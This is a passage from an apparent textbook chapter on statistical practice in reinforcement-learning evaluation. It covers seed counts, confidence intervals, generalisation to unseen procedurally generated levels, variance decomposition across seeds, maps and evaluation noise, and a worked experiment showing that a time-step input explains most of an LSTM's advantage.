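Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. With five runs per method, the smallest difference that can be reliably detected is about 9 points, nearly twice the spread. The formula somewhat underestimates this figure for such small samples.

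Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, uses this calculation to budget training runs for language models. It requires an estimate of s, usually from a few trial runs. If five trial runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the true value could plausibly be from 3 to 14, even if the scores are normally distributed. Detecting a 5-point gain could then take as few as 6 runs or as many as 130. The formula is best used to rule out hopeless experiments, such as a search for a 2-point gain with five runs.

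Pairing, which means testing two methods on the same sequence of starting positions and chance events, can reduce the number of runs needed. A difficult sequence should lower both scores, so the difference between them will vary less. When the paired scores have a correlation of r, the required number of runs is multiplied by 1 − r, so a correlation of 0.5 would halve it. Patterson and colleagues advise using separate seeds for the agent and the environment to make pairing possible. With one shared seed, two networks of different sizes draw different amounts of random numbers at initialisation, so the environments no longer match. Pairing helps little if small differences early in training soon make the two agents behave in unrelated ways.

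### Intervals from few runs

Besides being wide, a confidence interval can miss the true value. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, checked how often this happens, using eight algorithms and 14 small, classic environments. They ran each algorithm about 334,000 times on each environment and treated the results as the true values. Then, for each of several sample sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm and environment, they drew 1,000 smaller datasets and calculated 95% bootstrap intervals for each.

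Jordan and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals became reliable at 10, 50 or 100 runs, depending on how they weighted the environments. The intervals that were reliable at 10 runs were so only because they were too wide to separate the algorithms. The researchers therefore advise against relying on bootstrap intervals in general benchmarks with fewer than 100 runs per algorithm and environment. Identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs or more, unless it was clearly ahead on every task.

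This doesn't necessarily conflict with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that ten runs were enough, because the two studies used different standards. Agarwal and colleagues checked intervals for one algorithm's median and IQM over 26 games. Jordan and colleagues used the mean, which keeps the failed runs in, and required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at the same time. Ten runs may be enough to describe one method's typical performance over many tasks without being enough to rank eight methods.

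Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms on eight tasks from *CRAX*, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent has to earn rewards while limiting unsafe behaviour, such as entering hazard zones. They used 20 seeds for each algorithm on each task and calculated how the 95% interval narrowed as they added seeds. On average, the interval was the mean plus or minus about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With three seeds, the algorithms' intervals overlapped for most of training and did not show which algorithm was better.

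On two tasks, the interval was narrower with 3 seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree and the next 17 varied more. A reader who saw only the first three runs could not have known this, so a narrow interval from three runs is weak evidence that a method is consistent.

Tomilin and colleagues chose ten seeds for most of their experiments because using more than five improved precision only slightly on most tasks. That is a reasonable way to divide a fixed budget, but the interval with five seeds, 22% on either side, is still too wide to detect a 5% improvement. On the hardest tasks, the interval stayed at about 30% even with 20 seeds because the agent sometimes failed to learn a useful policy.

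### When more runs are unaffordable

Hardly anyone has the computing power to train a large model 100 times. Agarwal and colleagues cite an estimate that five runs on each of about 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. At that rate, 100 runs per game would take more than 20,000 days. Tanaka and Mahmood accept that their percentile measure is less suitable when a single run needs a great deal of computing, as with large language models.

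Faster simulators make repeated runs more practical in some cases. On one CRAX task, a full PPO run of 500 million steps takes 13 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. Tomilin and colleagues completed their whole evaluation in two weeks and estimate that the equivalent on an older benchmark would have taken nearly a year. Faster simulators help much less when the model itself accounts for most of the computation, as it often does for language-model agents, or when training takes place on a physical robot. Agarwal and colleagues also doubt that cheaper computing will solve the problem, because researchers tend to move on to more demanding benchmarks.

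Cost is a good reason not to demand 100 runs from everyone, but an expensive run is no more informative about the next run than a cheap one. Verma retracted an early claim that storing a language model's weights in a compressed format caused no loss of quality. The claim rested on a single seed and failed when Verma checked it against a stricter standard for the number of runs.

Jordan and colleagues suggest that researchers with small budgets make weaker claims and ask different questions. One run can show that something is possible or support a controlled experiment on how an algorithm works. A researcher can save a point in training, change one component, train briefly, measure the effect, then return to the saved point and try another version. This requires far less computation than a full set of repeated runs. It can show how the component affected learning from that point, but not how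 often the whole method succeeds.

Skipping repeated training runs matters more if the policy will later be retrained. A company that trains one policy and never changes it can focus on testing that policy, and how other runs might have failed matters little. If it retrains every month, each new version is another draw from the same distribution of training outcomes. With a 5% failure rate, the chance of at least one failed run within a year is about 46%.

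## What tests on unseen instances show

Suppose researchers train the robot on 200 maps from a generator, then test it on 100 new maps from the same generator. If it reaches the charger on 90 of them, they can claim that this policy works on roughly 90% of the maps the generator produces.

A test on unseen maps supports claims only about maps from the same generator. If that generator never produces a corridor one square wide, the result is no evidence about narrow corridors.

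### CoinRun

The best-known early experiment of this kind used CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe and colleagues built for the purpose. The character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right, past obstacles that kill it on contact. The coin is the only reward. Researchers can generate as many levels as they like.

Cobbe and colleagues trained eight agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels. A ninth agent got a new random level in every episode, about 2 million in all. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, and the researchers then averaged its results over 10,000 episodes. They repeated the whole experiment five times with fresh training sets, using both a small neural network and a deeper one. The percentages of levels solved were as follows:

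| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 98% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| New level each episode | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially, doing worse on new levels than on their training levels. With 16,000 training levels, the small network still showed some overfitting and had a gap of 1.7 percentage points between training and new levels. The deeper network's gap was 0.3 points, less than the variation between repeats.

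The small network's gap between training and unseen levels narrowed with extra training levels, but about a third of that narrowing came from its training results falling from 99% to 89%. The extra levels therefore improved results on unseen levels less than the change in the gap suggests.

The figure of 4,000 does not apply to every game. In a maze game from the same paper, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those but only 87% of new ones. The gap closed at about 128,000 training mazes.

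Testing on unseen levels also let the researchers compare remedies. With 500 training levels, covering random patches of the screen during training improved results on new levels. Replacing some of the agent's moves with random ones also helped, although Zhang and colleagues had shown in mazes that memorisation can survive such randomness. The 98% result applies only to levels with the coin at the far right, and a CoinRun agent may run straight past a coin placed elsewhere.

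### Procgen

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Procgen, a benchmark whose games include the earlier CoinRun. Training is usually limited to 200 levels, and Kirk and colleagues also give a limit of 25 million steps. Results on CoinRun suggest that 200 levels are few enough to cause serious overfitting, so Procgen is good for comparing methods that reduce it.

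In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) credits *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (2024) with gains from combining a larger network with a change to the learning algorithm. Keshari's own measurements are more recent but are not competitive with the highest scores, because most of the agents trained for only 8 million steps. They are useful because they include a baseline that Keshari calls the random floor, the average return of a policy that picks every move at random on the same levels.

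Keshari also tested each trained policy in two ways. "Sampled" means that the program draws each move according to the policy's probabilities, and "greedy" means that it always takes the most probable move. These are the returns on unseen levels for four of the eight games:

| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 1.7 | 18.4 | 17.9 |
| Fruitbot | −2.7 | 22.9 | 25.8 |
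| Miner | 1.2 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| Heist | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

Sampled policies were clearly above the floor on five of the eight games, but on Heist they did no better than random moves. When Keshari extended the training to 25 million steps, the return on Heist's training levels rose to 6.9, well above their floor of 3.5. The return on unseen levels did not improve, which tests on the training levels alone would not have shown.

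The Miner result shows how much a test can depend on a detail of the code. The same networks scored five times the random floor when they sampled their moves and about half the floor when they chose moves greedily. Keshari examined 12 published Procgen codebases and found that 11 tested agents on unseen levels. All 11 sampled moves for this type of agent, but nine did not set this choice explicitly in their testing code.

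Some Procgen scores come from training levels rather than unseen ones. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026), for example, reports final returns on the 200 levels its agents trained on.

### Why a finite set of levels rewards recognition

More training on a fixed set of levels can make a policy worse on new ones, even if the learning algorithm works perfectly. Bertran and colleagues proved why, using their definition of an instance as a level in which the result of every possible sequence of actions is fixed in advance. The argument has four steps:

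1. On one such level, a policy that knows the level and its own past moves can predict exactly what will happen next.
2. On a finite set of levels, the only uncertainty is which level the agent is on, and each observation narrows this down. If only one training level has two enemies before the first platform, meeting them identifies the level.
3. The agent's history therefore helps to predict the future in ways that the current state does not. The game as a whole still has the Markov property, but the training set has lost it.
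4. A policy that uses this extra information can always ignore it and behave like a general policy. The best policy that recognises levels must therefore score at least as well in training as the best general one.

Write π_level for the best policy on the training set, and π_general for the best policy that relies only on what the agent can infer about the current state. Then

J(π_level, train) ≥ J(π_general, train)

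J(π_general, all levels) ≥ J(π_level, all levels)

A simplified version of the example in their appendix shows how large the difference can be. A machine has ten buttons. Button 1 gives a point on 60% of presses and each of the others on 20%, so the best general policy always presses button 1 and averages 0.6 points per press. Training, however, replays one recording in which the result of every button at every press is fixed. At each press, the chance that all ten buttons fail is 0.4 × 0.8⁹, or about 5%, so at least one gives a point about 95% of the time. A policy that has memorised the recording and picks at random among the buttons that give a point therefore averages about 0.95 points per press in training, but the same presses average about 0.31 on a new recording.

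The advantage of recognising levels in the theorem comes from learning things the agent can't otherwise know, such as what is round a corner or when the next slip will come. If the robot can see the whole map and its wheels never slip, it gains nothing from knowing the map's number, and the best general policy does equally well in training.

Bertran and colleagues found the predicted pattern in CoinRun, where the coin is worth 10 points. An agent trained on 500 levels averaged 9.74 on those levels and 7.47 on new ones. An agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels averaged 9.14 on the same 500 and 9.05 on new ones. Anyone who chose between the agents by their scores on the 500 levels would have picked the one that did worse on new levels.

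When both agents succeeded on one of the 500 levels, the agent trained on unlimited levels took about five frames longer on average, in episodes of about 45 to 50 frames. The researchers compare the faster agent to a speedrunner, who knows a level by heart and can jump without checking for hazards at the landing point. The time difference varied a lot between levels, so memorisation explains only part of the faster agent's behaviour.

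They also derived a limit on the average size of the difference between the return on n training levels and the return on all levels:

average |J(π, train) − J(π, all levels)| ≤ √(2C² × MI / n)

C is the width of the range of possible returns. MI is the mutual information between the policy and its training set, or how much the policy reveals about the levels it trained on. With 200 levels and returns between 0 and 1, the limit on the gap is 0.1 if MI is about 1.4 bits. MI is very hard to measure in a large neural network, so the formula is more useful as an explanation than as a test. It implies that the gap can be limited by training on more levels or by making the policy retain less about each one.

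### One training level, a few, or nearly all

A tester who can control only the level seed can train the agent on one level, on a small set of levels, or on all levels except some held out for testing. Kirk and colleagues treat these as three separate protocols, and the same score means something different under each.

| Training levels | What a good score on unseen levels supports | What a poor score may mean |
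|---|---|---|
| One | The agent learned something general from a single example | One level did not contain enough information |
| A small set, such as 200 | The agent learned more than its training levels | The agent memorised the levels, or they were too few to cover the game |
| All except held-out levels | The agent can play the game as a whole | The agent cannot learn the game well even with plenty of variety |

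Generalising from a single training level is so hard that Kirk and colleagues found no benchmark with purely seed-generated levels that required it. In the dungeon game NetHack, for example, an agent trained on one level may meet creatures on the next that it has never encountered. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) does train each agent on one level, in small grid worlds, and tests it on 1,000 others. The aim was to collect a wide range of scores, including zeros, for a program that predicts how well an agent will generalise.

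At the other extreme, an agent that gets a new level in every episode has little chance to memorise any of them. Under this condition, both CoinRun networks had a gap of less than one point between training and test performance, but the small network solved 90% of new levels and the deeper one solved 98%, a difference that memorisation does not explain. Kirk and colleagues regard testing on unseen instances as a weak test of generalisation, but they would still make it the minimum standard for reinforcement learning, in place of testing on the training environment.

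A small training set is the best choice for detecting memorisation, provided that the test levels are new to the agent. In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) distinguish test levels that an agent could have reached during training from those it could not. If a test starts a robot on a different square of a training map, the robot may already have crossed that square on its way to the charger. A policy that had memorised the right move for every square it could reach would get a perfect score. The robot cannot have encountered a new arrangement of walls during training, because no sequence of moves on the old map leads to it.

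### How many test levels are needed

Suppose a policy fails on a proportion p of the levels from some source. The probability that it passes n independently drawn levels without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a perfect result at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n maps without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. The limit is about 3% after 100 maps without a failure, 1% after 300 and 0.1% after 3,000. With one failure in n maps, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n.

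Even if the robot succeeds on all 100 test maps, it could still have a failure rate of 3% on new ones. At 50 trips a day on new maps, that would mean about ten failures a week.

The rule requires independent trials, so a hundred attempts on one map count as only one draw from the generator. Ten attempts on each of 20 maps may provide much less evidence than one attempt on each of 200. A fixed number of episodes gives the best estimate of the overall failure rate when each episode uses a new map.

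Even a correct estimate of the overall failure rate can hide a situation in which the policy always fails. If one map in 1,000 contains a type of dead end that traps the robot, a test on 100 maps has a 90% chance of including none. This hardly matters if the robot will work on maps from the same generator, but it matters a great deal in a building full of such dead ends. The 3/n limit applies only to maps from the same source as the test maps.

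### Instances chosen by hand

In many tests, researchers pick one or two instances that seem typical or that earlier papers used, instead of drawing instances at random. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined how this affects comparisons between training methods. They trained a new policy for each instance, so they tested whether a method works across a family of problems, not whether one policy transfers to unseen instances.

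The main case study compared six methods of controlling traffic lights, four of which used reinforcement learning, on 164 intersections based on Salt Lake City. Each method was scored by its average delay per vehicle relative to a simple controller with fixed timings, so a score below 1 means less delay than that controller. On the single intersection used as the earlier benchmark, a reinforcement learning method called IPPO scored 0.84. Over all 164, weighted by how common each type of intersection was, it scored 1.7, the worst of the six. All four learning methods did worse than the two conventional ones, one of which was a fixed-time controller with tuned timings.

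Jayawardana and colleagues caution that this result is not a case against reinforcement learning for traffic lights. The weights come from one city, and another city's weights might produce a different ranking. The result does show that one intersection was a poor basis for the original ranking. Testing on a single version was also a poor way to compare algorithms in simpler tasks. Four algorithms got a perfect score on the standard version of cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, but their scores differed over 576 versions.

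When a family is too large to test in full, they suggest grouping similar instances, testing one from the centre of each group and weighting its score by the size of the group. For the traffic lights, this generally gave better estimates than random sampling with the same number of instances. The estimates were reasonably accurate once the sample reached half of the family, which still requires a lot of training. They also recommend publishing the chosen instances and showing the whole distribution of scores, so that readers can see where a method fails.

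### Finding out what varied

Researchers can easily draw a random sample of levels by seed, but the results are hard to explain. If the robot succeeds on 90% of its training maps and 70% of new ones, the new maps may have longer routes, narrower corridors or unfamiliar combinations of obstacles, and researchers cannot tell which from the seeds. Kirk and colleagues therefore criticise benchmarks that rely purely on seeds. They prefer environments in which researchers can set the main features and a generator fills in the details.

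Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, changed one visual feature at a time in a platform game whose physics and rewards stayed the same. They built 34 pairs of training and test conditions in six groups, and trained agents with PPO ten times on each pair. Any loss of performance within a pair must come from how the policy reacts to the changed picture.

| What changed | Success in training condition | Success in changed condition |
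|---|---|---|
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 83% | 11% |
| Lighting effects | 82% | 16% |
| Colour of the level layout | 86% | 32% |
| Background | 90% | 42% |
| Distracting objects | 81% | 56% |
| Appearance of the agent | 76% | 60% |

A policy that ignores the screen and keeps pressing "right" and "jump" succeeds 59% of the time, although it incurs heavy penalties for jumping. Under the changed filters, the trained policies reached the finish far less often than this. They still covered most of the distance, on average only 12% less than before, so measuring progress alone would have missed most of the failure.

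Isolating a feature can also suggest a remedy. Agents trained on a black background lost 92% of their success rate on a purple one, while agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost only 19% on purple, lime and indigo ones.

The table is not a general ranking of visual changes, because Cherepanov and colleagues selected the pairs after a trial with the same algorithm, and the row for layout colour is based on a single pair. Changing one feature at a time also misses failures that occur only when two features change together, such as a dim light in front of a dark background. A random sample of levels gives a better estimate of overall performance, so the two kinds of test work best together.

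The scores are also somewhat generous because the researchers recorded each run's best result at any point in training, separately for the original and the changed condition. They did this to find out how much transfer was possible, but a developer who cannot test in the changed condition would not know which version of the policy to keep.

### Keeping the test levels unseen

Choosing a version of a policy by its test score leaks information from the test set into the policy, even though the agent never trains on a test level. Luck inflates the winning score, just as it does for the best of several training runs. If 20 versions of the robot's policy each have a true success rate of 80%, and their failures are unrelated, the best score on the same 100 maps will be about 87%.

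A method can also overfit when researchers adjust its settings until it does well on a few familiar environments. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, in *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, call this "method overfitting". They propose judging a method on many problems from a generalised domain, a problem generator with explicit parameters for the kinds of variation the method should cope with. This makes it harder to tune a method to one instance, but it doesn't prevent tuning to the generator. A method that researchers have adjusted for years on Procgen's 16 games may suit those games in particular, even if every test level is new.

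The usual protection is to use three sets of levels: one for training, one for choosing between versions and one for a single final test. This is easy with a generator, because the team can draw new level seeds after it has finalised the policy. It is much harder if each instance is a real building.

*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) applies the same principle to AI agents that choose training data for language models. The agent gets detailed results from one test suite as it works, while a second suite stays hidden until after the final round. The reported accuracy comes only from the hidden suite. If a model improves only on the visible tests, the agent has probably fitted its choices to the feedback.

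### Checking the route as well as the result

A success count records only whether each test run succeeded, so a robot that heads steadily for the charger scores the same as one that wanders into it by accident. In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) propose checking every step of the route with a function they call a certificate.

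The method applies to a sequence of similar tasks, such as driving a car to a goal without hitting an obstacle, where each task moves the start or the goal a little further. The certificate gives a number to each state in each task, and it has to meet four conditions on a set of demonstrations:

- The number is never negative in a safe state.
- It falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the car reaches the goal.
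- It is lower in later tasks than in earlier ones.
- It is negative in every unsafe state.

If the number starts at 10 on a route and falls by at least 0.5 per step without going below zero, the car must reach the goal within 20 steps. It also cannot hit the obstacle, because the number would be negative there.

Subramanian and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the certificate, using demonstrations from the first four or five tasks in each sequence. They then ran several reinforcement learning agents on later tasks and counted how often the conditions failed along each route. Agents with fewer violations solved more of the new tasks. Unlike a plain success rate, the violations also show where on a route an agent began to go wrong.

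The mathematical guarantee covers only the demonstrations, and only if the network meets all four conditions on them. The certificate is itself a neural network, so it may be wrong on an unseen task. Some of the agreement with success rates comes from how violations are counted, because every step after a collision counts as one.

The experiments were also small, with 15 unseen tasks in some environments and six in others. These tasks were the next ones in a sequence that moves steadily away from the training tasks, so they test extrapolation, and the 3/n rule does not apply. Even if they had been drawn at random, a perfect result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 18% for 15 tasks and up to 39% for six. The method also needs good demonstrations, which may be hard to get for a complicated task. For now, a certificate is more useful for diagnosing failures than for reducing the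 number of test levels.

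## Measuring seeds, instances and evaluation noise in one experiment

A policy's test score depends on how its training run went, which maps the tester chose and how lucky its moves were. In *Memory or a Clock?*, published in October 2026, Reveron-Fonseca measured all three effects in a single experiment, on the small grid where an agent must pick up a red ball. In a pilot with three training seeds, an agent with memory had beaten one without by 17 to 42 percentage points. Reveron-Fonseca wanted to know how much of such a gap is noise, and whether the rest comes from memory.

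### Two agents on a small grid

The grid has 7 × 7 squares and contains the ball and a green key, which is only a distraction. The agent sees a 5 × 5 patch in front of it, so the ball is often out of sight. Picking up the ball at step t earns 1 − 0.9t/32 points, and an agent that hasn't picked it up after 32 steps gets nothing. An agent that moves at random succeeds on about 14% of the test maps.

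One agent was an MLP, a simple neural network that chooses each move from the current view alone. The other was an LSTM, a network that also carries a state between steps, which is a set of numbers it can use as a memory. Reveron-Fonseca trained both agents with the same 30 training seeds, for a total of 60 runs of 200,000 steps each. The agents trained on 64 maps, and Reveron-Fonseca tracked their progress on a separate set of 32. The final score came from one attempt at each of 64 test maps. The three replays of each saved policy used the same maps as its original test.

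The LSTM succeeded on 84.0% of the test maps and the MLP on 58.9%. The gap was 25.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.8 to 29.5. The LSTM was ahead on 29 of the 30 seeds and tied on the other.

### Splitting a score into its parts

To separate the sources of variation, Reveron-Fonseca borrowed a model from generalizability theory, a branch of statistics with a long history in the analysis of test scores. Each attempt counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For training seed s, map m and repeat r, the model is

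y(s, m, r) = μ + A(s) + B(m) + AB(s, m) + e(s, m, r)

- μ is the average over everything.
- A(s) is the seed effect: how much better or worse than average the policy from that training run is.
- B(m) is the map effect: how much easier or harder the map is for every policy.
- AB(s, m) is the seed-by-map effect. One policy may cope unusually well with a map that other policies find hard.
- e(s, m, r) is evaluation noise, the luck of a single attempt.

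The replays are essential for separating the effect of the instance from evaluation noise. If a policy attempts a map only once and fails, it may always fail there or it may have been unlucky.

Each effect has a variance, written σ². If a tester averages the scores over n_s training seeds, n_m maps and n_r attempts per map, the variance of that average is

Var = σ²_seed / n_s + σ²_seed×map / (n_s × n_m) + σ²_noise / (n_s × n_m × n_r) + σ²_map / n_m

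Each term's divisor shows what reduces it. Only more training runs reduce the seed term. More runs or more maps reduce the seed-by-map term, and increasing any of the counts reduces the noise term. Only more maps reduce the map term, because every policy faces the same ones. The map term applies only to claims about new maps, so a tester comparing two agents on these 64 maps can leave it out.

### A worked example

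Suppose a tester compares two training methods on the same seeds and the same 64 maps, with one attempt per map. The gap between the methods has a seed variance of 0.01, a seed-by-map variance of 0.04 and a noise variance of 0.12 (all invented). The variance of the gap from one pair of runs is then

V = 0.01 + 0.04/64 + 0.12/64 = 0.0125

Noise is much the largest of the three variances for a single attempt, but after averaging over 64 maps it contributes less than 0.002. The number of paired seeds needed to detect a 10-point gap comes from the same calculation as for independent runs, without the factor of 2 because V is already the variance of a difference:

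n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0125 / 0.1² ≈ 9.8

So the tester needs about 10 seeds. Using four times as many maps lowers V only to 0.0106 and the number of seeds needed to 9. Even with unlimited maps, the tester would still need 8 seeds, because most of V comes from real differences between training runs.

Suppose the gap also varies across maps, with a variance of 0.05, because some maps favour one method. For a claim about new maps, testing on 64 maps adds 0.05/64, or about 0.0008, to the variance of the estimated gap. This term alone gives a standard error of 2.8 points, so the 95% interval would extend at least 5.5 points either way, however many training seeds were used.

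Reveron-Fonseca's results show the same limit. The MLP's map variance was 0.091, which alone makes the interval for its success on new maps about ±7 points. Adding seeds cannot narrow this to ±5 points, which by the formula would take at least 140 maps. Estimating the gap between the agents to within ±5 points takes 21 seeds on the fixed test maps but 178 seeds for new maps.

### Where the variation came from

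The MLP's final scores show how averaging over maps changes the balance:

| Source | Variance for one attempt | Variance after averaging over 64 maps |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | 0.0032 | 0.0032 |
| Seed-by-map | 0.0184 | 0.0003 |
| Evaluation noise | 0.1313 | 0.0021 |

Evaluation noise therefore accounts for 37% of the variance between training runs for the MLP, 16% for the LSTM and 25% for the gap. With one attempt per map, it would take 3 seeds to detect a 20-point gap, 11 seeds for a 10-point gap and 43 seeds for a 5-point gap. With three attempts per map, a 5-point gap would take 36 seeds. The pilot used three seeds, so it could only have detected a gap of about 20 points or more.

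Using the same seeds for both agents probably didn't reduce the noise in their comparison much. The scores had standard deviations of 8.7 points for the LSTM and 8.2 for the MLP. If they were uncorrelated, the gap would have a standard deviation of about 12, which is roughly what its published interval implies. Pairing worked far better in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025), which found correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 between paired runs of an economic simulation with and without a universal basic income. Those two versions differed in a single policy instrument, whereas an LSTM and an MLP are different networks from the start.

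### The "task acquired" verdict

Researchers often reduce a learning curve to a yes-or-no judgement of whether the agent learned the task. In practice, Reveron-Fonseca's rule required at least 75% success on the 32 progress maps at two checks in a row. By this rule, 26 of the 30 LSTM runs learned the task, and none of the MLP runs did.

When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved policies with new random draws, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs. Evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance in the verdict. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that acquire the task would take 93 seeds, or 46 with three evaluations per run.

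The fixed threshold causes this problem. An LSTM's score over 32 maps has a standard error of roughly 5 points, so a policy with a true success rate near 75% can fall on either side of the threshold by chance. The verdict separated these two agents easily, 26 to 0, but it detects small differences poorly. The 76% is a rough estimate because the interval for the seed variance includes zero.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, found a similar problem when training a small language model on maths questions. They labelled a question hard if the model solved it at most 10% of the time. With 32 answers per question, two evaluations of the same model produced lists of hard questions with an overlap of 0.80, where 1 means identical lists. The overlap between models trained with different seeds was 0.75. Resampling answers from one model therefore reproduced about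 81% of the apparent disagreement between seeds.

### Evaluation noise in other experiments

Evaluation noise matters most when there are few trials, as is usually the case with physical robots. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports repeated tests of the same trained policies on a robot arm, in blocks of ten trials. Two blocks have to differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, since even 1 success against 6 gives p = 0.06.

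For *Let's Play Again*, researchers trained three algorithms on five Atari games with 10 seeds each, then played 100 games with every trained policy. In one case all 10 policies had similar, widely spread scores, so anyone who played only a few games with each could easily have mistaken luck for a difference between training seeds. On the game Q\*bert, one algorithm averaged 2,425 points, but its policies rarely scored near that because their scores fell into two clusters. The researchers recommend publishing the whole distribution of scores, which takes little extra computation because playing more games requires no more training.

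Other experiments have found very little evaluation noise. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), repeating a test of the same policy always gave the same result. The training seed explained at most 10% of the variance, and most of the rest came from the training batch and unexplained differences between runs. Zero measured noise can be misleading, though, if the test reuses the same random draws, as Reveron-Fonseca's standard evaluation did.

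The balance can also depend on the algorithm. Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, split the scores from roughly 27,000 training runs into the effects of task, hyperparameters, training seed and test episode. On seven tasks with continuous actions, such as simulated walking, differences between tasks made up about 75% of the variance for algorithms that learn from single steps, but 24–45% for variants that learn from longer sequences. Variances from one experiment may therefore be a poor guide for planning another, and a short pilot with repeated evaluations is safer.

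### Memory or a clock?

After showing that the 25-point gap was real, Reveron-Fonseca asked what caused it. The LSTM had nearly four times as many trainable weights as the MLP and, unlike the MLP, could count its steps.

The second part of the experiment separated these explanations. Reveron-Fonseca trained a larger MLP, about the size of the LSTM, and an LSTM whose state was erased at every step. Some versions also received the current time step, a "clock", as an extra input. Each agent trained for 300,000 steps on 10 or 20 new seeds.

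For the final comparison, Reveron-Fonseca prepared a sealed test set of 64 maps that no agent had seen. A program picked the maps without loading any trained model and rejected any map that matched an earlier layout. Reveron-Fonseca fixed the main analysis before opening the set, and the software blocked reopening the set for a different analysis. Each policy made four attempts at every map.

| Agent | Keeps a memory | Receives the time step | Success on sealed maps |
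|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Yes | No | 95.0% |
| LSTM with state erased | No | No | 67.0% |
| LSTM with state erased | No | Yes | 91.5% |
| Larger MLP | No | No | 65.1% |
| Larger MLP | No | Yes | 91.7% |
| Small MLP | No | No | 61.9% |
| Small MLP | No | Yes | 90.7% |

Before the runs, Reveron-Fonseca predicted that the LSTM would beat the larger MLP with a clock by at least 15 points. It won by 3.3 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 6.0. Erasing the LSTM's state lowered its score by 28 points, so it relied on that state, but a clock alone restored about 24 of those points. Of the 34-point gap between the small MLP and the LSTM, the clock accounted for 78% and the larger network for 9%. That left 13% for anything else the LSTM could do, including remembering where things were.

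Knowing the time probably helps because the reward falls as the episode goes on. Picking up the ball earns 0.89 points at step 4 but only 0.21 at step 28. The learning algorithm, A2C, evaluates each move using a prediction of future reward. Without a clock, the MLP has to make the same prediction for the same view at both steps, so it will be wrong at one or both.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) had described this problem years earlier in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. In their simplest example, an agent can wait for no reward, or jump for 1 point and then lose a point at every later step. The best policy is to jump just before time runs out, which is impossible for an agent that doesn't know how much time is left.

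Reveron-Fonseca also found that the trained LSTM's state encoded the time step. A linear function of the state explained 84% of the variation in the time step, up from 52% before training.

### How far the result reaches

These results come from one task, one learning algorithm and very small networks. Reveron-Fonseca added several of the clock comparisons after seeing earlier results, and did not try a reward that ignores time, which would have tested the explanation directly. The intervals for the sealed maps reflect only the variation between training seeds. By Reveron-Fonseca's formula, a claim about all maps from the generator would need wider intervals.

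The clock explains much less on some other tasks. In *POPGym*, Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues (2023) compared 13 types of network on 15 tasks that hide part of the state. On a scale from −1 to 1, an MLP averaged −0.01 without the time step and 0.05 with it, while the best memory network reached 0.33. These scores exclude navigation, where memory-free networks did surprisingly well. Morad and colleagues still recommended the MLP with a clock as a standard comparison, and Reveron-Fonseca's result is a good reason to include one whenever episodes have a time limit.

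Memory tests can mislead in other ways. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024) describes an agent that seemed to have good long-term memory when the delay between a clue and its use varied, but failed when the delay was always long.

### Adding changed dynamics

Reveron-Fonseca kept the dynamics the same throughout, but the model has room for another factor. Suppose a tester runs every trained robot on every map at n_d different levels of floor slipperiness. For a comparison of two methods on those maps and floors, the variance for one pair of runs becomes

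V = σ²_seed + σ²_seed×map / n_m + σ²_seed×dyn / n_d + σ²_seed×map×dyn / (n_m × n_d) + σ²_noise / (n_m × n_d × n_r)

The seed-by-dynamics term, σ²_seed×dyn, would be large if policies that perform equally well on a dry floor perform differently on a slippery one. Testing only on dry floors could not reveal this difference.

A claim about other floors needs a further term, σ²_dyn / n_d, which works like the map term. If σ²_dyn were 0.04 and the tester used four levels of slipperiness, that term alone would make the interval about ±20 points, however many maps and seeds the test included. A claim that also covers new maps would need the map term and a term for combinations of map and floor.

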